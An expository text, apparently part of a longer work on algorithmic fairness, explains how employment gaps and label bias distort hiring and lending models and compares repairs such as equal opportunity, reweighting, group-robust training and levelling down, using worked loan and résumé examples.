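Human employers penalise employment gaps. *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, a British field experiment with 9,022 applications, tested résumés that listed the number of years worked in each job instead of the dates. These résumés received 15% more callbacks than ordinary résumés with a gap and 8% more than ordinary résumés without one. Ordinary résumés with a gap therefore received about 6% fewer callbacks than those without ($1.08/1.15 = 0.94$).

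Explaining a gap in employment may help or harm an applicant. In an experiment by D'hert, recruiters judged breaks for childcare most negatively. Signs of flexibility improved the prospects of people who had been caring for others, but not those of the long-term unemployed. Someone who explains a gap by illness may reveal a disability, and GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it mentioned a disability, even as part of an award.

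As with the strict filters for web text, a small penalty does proportionally more harm when fewer applicants get through. If a gap lowers an applicant's score by 0.3 standard deviations, her chance of an interview falls from 50% to 38% when the employer interviews the top half of applicants, and from 10% to 5.7% when it interviews only the top 10%.

An employer can check whether the model penalizes career breaks by running each résumé through it twice, once with dates and once with years worked, and comparing the decisions. Total experience has to stay the same, or the employer can't tell a penalty for the gap from one for having worked less. If the decision changes, someone who hasn't seen the model's recommendation can review the application. Applicants don't have to explain the break or disclose an illness, and the test works even if nobody else in the pool has had a similar career.

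## Experiments that plant a known bias and try to remove it

Running a résumé through a model with and without a career break can show that the break changes the decision, but not which decision is right, because the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done the job. Amsterdam had the same problem with the people it never investigated.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a bias. They start with data whose labels they take to be correct, or invent a population. They then damage a copy in a known way, for instance by changing some of one group's "yes" labels to "no". They train a model on the damaged copy, apply a repair and score the result against the original labels. This shows clearly whether the repair worked, but only for the kind of damage the researchers chose.

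### When equal opportunity recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out mathematically which repairs should succeed. In their model, group A's records are accurate, but those of the disadvantaged group B can be damaged in two ways. Under-representation means each person in B with a positive label stays in the data only with probability $\beta$. Label bias means each positive label in B changes to a negative one with probability $\nu$.

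Suppose 800 people in group A and 200 in group B apply for loans. Half of each group have strong applications, and 80% of those applicants would repay. The other half have weak applications, and 20% would repay. The best rule is to accept the strong applicants and reject the weak ones, which is right for 80% of each group. Now suppose only one in five of B's repayers gets into the training data.

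| Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Repayers in the data | Defaulters in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strong | 320 | 80 | 320 | 80 |
| A, weak | 80 | 320 | 80 | 320 |
| B, strong | 80 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| B, weak | 20 | 80 | 4 | 80 |

In the damaged data, even B's strong applicants default more often than they repay. Rejecting everyone in B therefore produces 20 errors on B's records, compared with 24 for the best rule, so a model that minimises average error rejects them all. Among the real applicants, that model wrongly rejects half of group B.

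Equal opportunity requires the model to accept the same share of repayers in each group. The best rule meets this requirement even in the damaged data, where it accepts 320 of A's 400 repayers and 16 of B's 20, or 80% of each group. A model that rejects everyone in B accepts none of B's repayers, so it would have to reject everyone in A too. It would then make 420 mistakes in the damaged data, while the best rule makes 184. Under this requirement, the rule with the fewest mistakes in the damaged data is also the best rule for the real applicants.

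Statistical parity doesn't work here. The best rule accepts 50% of A's records but only 36 of B's 120, or 30%, so parity rules it out. The model that meets parity with the fewest mistakes accepts all of B's strong applicants and 24 of the weak ones. Among the real applicants, it accepts 64% of B and classifies 71% of the group correctly, which is much better than ordinary training but below the best rule's 80%. *How to be fair?* proves more generally that if one group's records are missing selectively and the other's aren't, even the correct model will usually select the groups at different rates in the damaged data, so forcing the rates to be equal overcorrects.

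Blum and Stangl also analysed reweighting, which Amsterdam used, and equalised odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal opportunity. The table shows which repairs can recover the best rule.

| Repair | Missing positives | Changed labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statistical parity | No | No | No |

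Reweighting fails on the combination because the two kinds of damage can cancel out in a group's overall repayment rate. Suppose that 30 of 120 people in B would repay, and that their applications identify them perfectly. Two thirds of the 90 defaulters are missing from the data, and half of the repayers are wrongly labelled as defaulters. The data then contain 15 positive labels and 45 negative ones, so the repayment rate is still a quarter. If a quarter of group A would also repay, the groups appear equal and reweighting changes nothing. But because half of B's repayers have a negative label, a model that accepts them all is no more accurate on these data than one that rejects them all.

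The success of equal opportunity depends on strong assumptions. The best rule must accept the same share of both groups and be wrong equally often in each, with its mistakes spread evenly, so the groups have equal base rates. The model must be able to treat the groups differently, which the law may forbid, and it needs unlimited data. Group A must also be large enough, and the outcome predictable enough, to make rejecting everyone too costly. For under-representation alone, the condition is

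$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)\beta - \eta\big) > 0,$$

where $r$ is group B's share of the population and $\eta$ is the error rate of the best rule. In the loan example, the left side is 0.47. If B makes up no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, recovery works for any severity of either kind of damage, as long as some correct positive labels remain.

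*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to other populations and types of model, provided that the most accurate rule is fair and robust.

The assumption most likely to fail for outliers is that the damage is unrelated to people's features. Suppose an employer overlooks good candidates in B mainly when they have unusual careers. The good candidates who remain in the data then mostly have conventional careers, and a model can accept 80% of them while rejecting nearly everyone with an unusual career.

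### Accuracy measured against the wrong labels

A biased label can also make a successful repair look like a failure. Suppose the same 200 people in group B are all in the data, but 80% of the repayers are labelled "default". Measured against these labels, rejecting everyone in B is 90% accurate and the best rule is 56% accurate. Measured against what people would really do, rejecting everyone is 50% accurate and the best rule is 80% accurate. A developer who has only the recorded labels would conclude that making the system fairer lowers accuracy in B by 34 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 30.

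In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) compared fairer models with ordinary ones, using simulated data and records of defendants scored by COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. They treated the recorded reoffending as the truth, added label bias to it, and chose test data in which both groups reoffended equally often. The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary ones when measured against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when measured against the original labels, and this advantage grew as the researchers added more bias.

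When the researchers kept the real difference in reoffending between the groups, requiring equal selection rates reduced accuracy until the planted bias was large enough, after which it improved accuracy. The requirement helped by correcting the false difference that the bias had added, but it reduced accuracy when it removed a difference present in the data the researchers took as true.

They then removed some of the protected group's positive examples from the training data, keeping label bias at 20%. Ordinary training became unfair to the protected group, while reweighting and a fairness penalty overcorrected and became unfair to the other group, much as parity does in the loan example. Their own method avoided this by applying the penalty to a separate set of people without labels:

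$$\text{penalty} = \big(\bar{p}_{\text{protected}} - \bar{p}_{\text{other}}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar{p}$ is a group's average predicted chance of a positive outcome. The method kept selection rates nearly equal however many examples were missing. But this separate set had no missing people, so a developer would need a representative sample of the population, even if nobody knows the outcomes.

NeurIPS published *Unlocking Fairness* in 2019. According to the meta-review, the reviewers found its ideas more interesting than those of most papers but were dissatisfied with the experiments. Later evidence from real judgements supports the main finding. *ABCFair* (2024) compared fairness methods on school data with both biased and unbiased labels. Fairer models were more accurate on the unbiased labels, and the methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. A developer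 who ranked methods on biased labels, as is usual, could therefore choose a poor one.

### Describing the bias in a program

A fairness requirement says what the results should look like. A developer who knows how the records went wrong can use that knowledge directly. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, built a system in which the user writes a short program describing the bias. A neural network predicts the unbiased label, the program converts the prediction into the label that the biased records would show, and training compares this with the actual record. For label bias, the conversion is

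$$P(\text{recorded yes}) = h(x)\,(1-\nu) + \big(1-h(x)\big)\,\rho.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the predicted chance of a true "yes", $\nu$ is the share of true "yes" labels recorded as "no", and $\rho$ is the share of true "no" labels recorded as "yes". Both $\nu$ and $\rho$ can differ between groups.

In the last loan example, 16% of B's strong applicants have a positive label. If the user correctly sets $\nu$ to 80% and $\rho$ to zero, the network learns a true chance of $0.16/0.2 = 80\%$. If the user sets $\nu$ to 70% instead, the network learns 53%, which is still enough to accept them. At 60%, it learns 40% and rejects them.

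The researchers also wrote templates for measurement bias and historical bias. With measurement bias, a recorded feature is wrong or misleading, but the outcome depends on the true one. For example, days worked in the past three years may understate the job stability of a woman who took maternity leave. With historical bias, discrimination has changed the feature itself, for example by lowering a person's income. The program estimates what the person's features would have been without discrimination and predicts from those. These predictions describe a world without that discrimination, so a bank that used them to forecast actual repayments could lose money. Whether the bank should accept that loss is a policy question that the experiment can't settle.

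On 10,000 invented records, the method came close to a network trained on unbiased data for all three kinds of bias. The other methods usually made selection rates equal but were less accurate. When the researchers gave the groups a real difference as well as a false one, their method removed only the false difference, while the others targeted both.

Another experiment used records of 856 students, for whom human annotators had predicted exam results. The organisers had primed the annotators to be biased against male students, but the real results were also available. The method predicted the real results better than the other repairs did, though not as well as a network trained on those results. A simpler program that assumed annotators never wrongly predicted a pass worked better than the full one. That may be because only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, too few to estimate how often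 annotators made that mistake.

The user has to know in advance what kind of bias is present and roughly how common it is. Training can't determine both the bias rate and the true answers, because different combinations fit the records equally well. If 16% of a group have a positive label, the labels could all be correct, or 80% of the group could deserve a positive label and most of them were wrongly labelled negative.

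Without outside research on the bias, the user needs both the biased and the true labels for some people. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that estimating $\nu$ to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 184 people in the disadvantaged group whose true label is positive. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 740. For a welfare office where 3% of applications contain serious errors, even the wider margin would mean investigating more than 6,000 randomly chosen applicants from that group. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) proposes avoiding the need to estimate error rates by selecting the training examples that label bias seems to affect least, but its experiments are on image classification.

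### When a fairness requirement does harm

In Blum and Stangl's model, some repayers in B are mislabeled as defaulters, but no defaulters are mislabeled as repayers, so the people with positive labels are still a representative sample of the real repayers. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, studied errors that go in both directions and are more common in some groups than in others.

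If a share $q$ of a group's positive labels are correct and the errors don't depend on people's features, then

$$\text{measured true positive rate} = q \times \text{TPR} + (1-q) \times \text{FPR},$$

where TPR and FPR are the real true and false positive rates. Suppose that half of the 800 people in A and half of the 200 in B would repay, and that their applications show perfectly who would. The records are right for A but wrong for a random 30% of B. Ordinary training still finds the perfect rule, because most of B's labels are right. But the perfect rule appears to accept 100% of A's repayers and only 70% of B's, so equal opportunity rules it out. The way to comply with the fewest recorded mistakes is to accept everyone in B. The model is then wrong about half of the group, and people who can't repay get loans.

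Wang and colleagues found similar harm in a test on US census records. They changed 30% of the women's labels at random, left the men's unchanged, and trained models with and without a requirement of equal true positive rates.

| | Women, ordinary | Women, with requirement | Men, ordinary | Men, with requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
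| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The true positive rates moved closer together, but accuracy fell for both sexes, and it fell more for men, whose labels were correct. The researchers propose corrections that use an estimate of each group's error rate. (One formula behind these corrections assumes that a model's decision tells us nothing about the true label once we know the recorded one. In the loan example, it would give the perfect rule a true positive rate of 58% in group B instead of 100%, so the corrections need testing against clean labels before anyone relies on them.)

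Repairs can also fail because they fit the training data too closely. In *Trusting Fair Data*, Duong and Conrad (2024) looked for records to delete that would make the groups' positive rates more equal. In the COMPAS data, deleting 46% of the training records cut the largest gap between groups from 21 percentage points to 1. Similar deletions cut the gap from 17 to 5 in census data and from 25 to 6 in bank-marketing data. They then trained several kinds of model and tested them on untouched data. Fairness showed no clear trend, and in one experiment the models became significantly less fair. They conclude that the method guarantees an improvement only in the training set.

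This may be partly because the search can make the totals match by choosing particular individuals, without much changing how the features relate to the outcome. The study also had no unbiased labels, so it can't show which models were closer to the truth. Duong and Conrad warn that deleting a small group altogether removes its gap and counts as perfectly fair, so they require at least one record from each group to remain. But a single record is far too little for a model to learn from.

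### Training for the worst-off group

The aim of training can also change from equal results to the best possible result for whichever group the model serves worst. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. At each step, training gives more weight to groups with high losses. In the earlier example of 9,900 people in one group and 100 in the other, ordinary training favours a model with error rates of 10% and 50% over one with 14% and 20%, because its average error is lower. Training for the worst-off group favours the second model.

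In one of their tests, the researchers planted a misleading cue by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and only 56 appeared on land. A large network can memorise all the training pictures, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves no worst group to improve. The method worked only when they also restrained the network, for instance by stopping training early. With that restraint, accuracy for the worst-off group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across their three datasets of pictures and text, while average accuracy stayed high.

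Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, balanced the groups by discarding examples or changing their weights. These simple methods matched more elaborate ones on the usual tests, trained faster and had no extra settings to choose. For the birds, discarding examples until each of the four combinations of bird and background has 56 pictures leaves 224, less than 5% of the data. The fact that this can work suggests that the difficulty in such tests is mostly the misleading cue. A group with patterns of its own may need far more data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change Is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found that they helped with only some kinds of difference between training and use.

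These methods need to know which group each training example belongs to. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, found a way to do without. Their method protects every group above a chosen size by training against the worst mixture of people that could be hidden in the data. The simplest version of the idea uses the fact that, for any group making up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data,

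$$\text{average loss in the group} \;\le\; \text{average loss over the worst } \alpha \text{ of all examples}.$$

Reducing the right-hand side therefore protects a group of that size even if nobody has identified it. In a test of text prediction, this method made minority users more satisfied. The researchers also showed that if poor service drives minority users away, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and a model trained the ordinary way then serves them even worse.

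The examples with the highest losses include both people the model serves badly and people with wrong labels. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a good model predicts the correct label for all of them, those 50 can make up half of the 100 examples with the highest losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that this kind of training performed poorly and unstably on large real datasets, partly because of outliers. Their solution ignores some of the examples with the very highest losses, but those may include the unusual people the method was meant to protect.

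Another substitute for group labels is to train a first model, then train a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report that this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Sagawa and colleagues' method. They still needed group labels for a small set of examples to choose the settings. Idrissi and colleagues likewise found that group labels matter most when choosing between finished models.

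None of these methods corrects biased labels, because they all take the recorded answers as true. In the loan example where 80% of B's repayers have the wrong label, a model that rejects everyone in B appears to be wrong about 10% of B and 20% of A, so training for the worst-off group would give the extra weight to A.

### Trusting the records or assuming equal groups

Every planted-bias experiment starts by declaring some labels correct, and anyone who uses real records has to make a similar judgement. *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision should depend on, such as ability, from the features that records contain, such as exam results. Nobody can observe ability directly, so any claim about how well the records reflect it is an assumption.

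Friedler and colleagues describe two opposite assumptions about records. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the records are roughly right. People with similar records then deserve similar decisions, and equalizing results across groups would mean treating similar people differently. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same ability. Gaps in the records then come from the way society produced or measured them, and treating people according to their records passes the disadvantage on. Friedler and colleagues showed that a method designed for one assumption can be unfair under the other.

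Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object that researchers too often treat a real difference between groups as an error. They argue that if a representative sample shows a difference, an accurate model must reproduce it, so a model can be accurate and give equal outcomes only when the groups do not differ. Equalising the results, they argue, replaces a description of the world with a view about how it should be.

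This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses Wick and colleagues' results to claim that fairness never reduces accuracy. But it doesn't refute the results, since a sample can represent the population perfectly and still have biased labels. In that case, equalising can bring predictions closer to the truth. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) draws the same distinction in causal terms and adjusts the data to approximate a world without unfair influences.

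The records can sometimes rule out part of an assumption. In a small invented dataset in *How to be fair?*, 45 of 63 men have a positive label, including every man with a doctorate and no man whose highest degree is a bachelor's. If label errors depend only on sex and the true label, the men's labels must all be correct, so 71% of men truly deserve a positive label. Only 10 of 37 women have one, but two thirds of the women with doctorates do. At most a third of the deserving women can therefore have been wrongly labelled negative, which means that at most 41% of women are deserving. Label bias therefore can't explain the whole gap between the sexes. But the data also fit a different assumption, that men and women with the same degree are equally deserving and that a third of the deserving women have the wrong label.

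Such a test still depends on a simple model of the errors, so outside evidence is usually more convincing. Wang and colleagues cite studies finding that Americans of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, while some states have sent Black men to prison on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate of white men. This evidence supports assuming that the groups have equal rates of drug offending. In the health-care case, it would be wrong to assume either that the records were accurate or that the groups were equal, because the cost records understated Black patients' needs and those patients were also sicker on average.

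### Making the better-served group worse off

Fairness methods can close a gap between two groups by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many methods do the latter, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a model that reads scans finds 90 of 100 cancers in group A and 70 of 100 in group B. Ignoring 20 of its correct alarms in A would make the detection rates equal and so satisfy equal opportunity. Twenty more people in A would have an undetected cancer, and nobody in B would be better off.

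Developers don't set out to close a gap by making results worse for the better-off group, but a method that measures only the gap scores this as highly as improving results for the worse-off group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers reduced performance in every group, and most in the groups that had done best. The change to AMAS's decisions in the Austrian test had a similar effect on men.

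Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum standard for each group, for example that the model must find at least 85% of cancers. The hospital would then have to improve results in B but could leave A's unchanged. But if the model doesn't improve, finding more cancers in B means lowering the threshold there, which produces more false alarms and unnecessary biopsies. Better data or equipment might avoid that, but would cost money.

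Defenders of equalising can reply that some of the apparent losses aren't real. In the loan example with changed labels, the best rule looks much less accurate than rejecting everyone in B only because the labels are wrong. Where places are limited, as in the American care programme, giving more of them to one group leaves fewer for the other. This redistribution can be justified if the people who gain need the places more. Some egalitarians also hold that unequal treatment by a public body is wrong in itself, even if ending it gives nobody better treatment. On that view, a police force might reasonably stop using a face recognition setting that works well for only some groups, but the same argument is much harder to accept for a cancer scan.

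Readers can easily check whether a repair levels down if the developer publishes each group's results before and after it. In Wang and colleagues' census test, the smaller gap in true positive rates would look like a success to anyone who didn't also see the accuracy figures.
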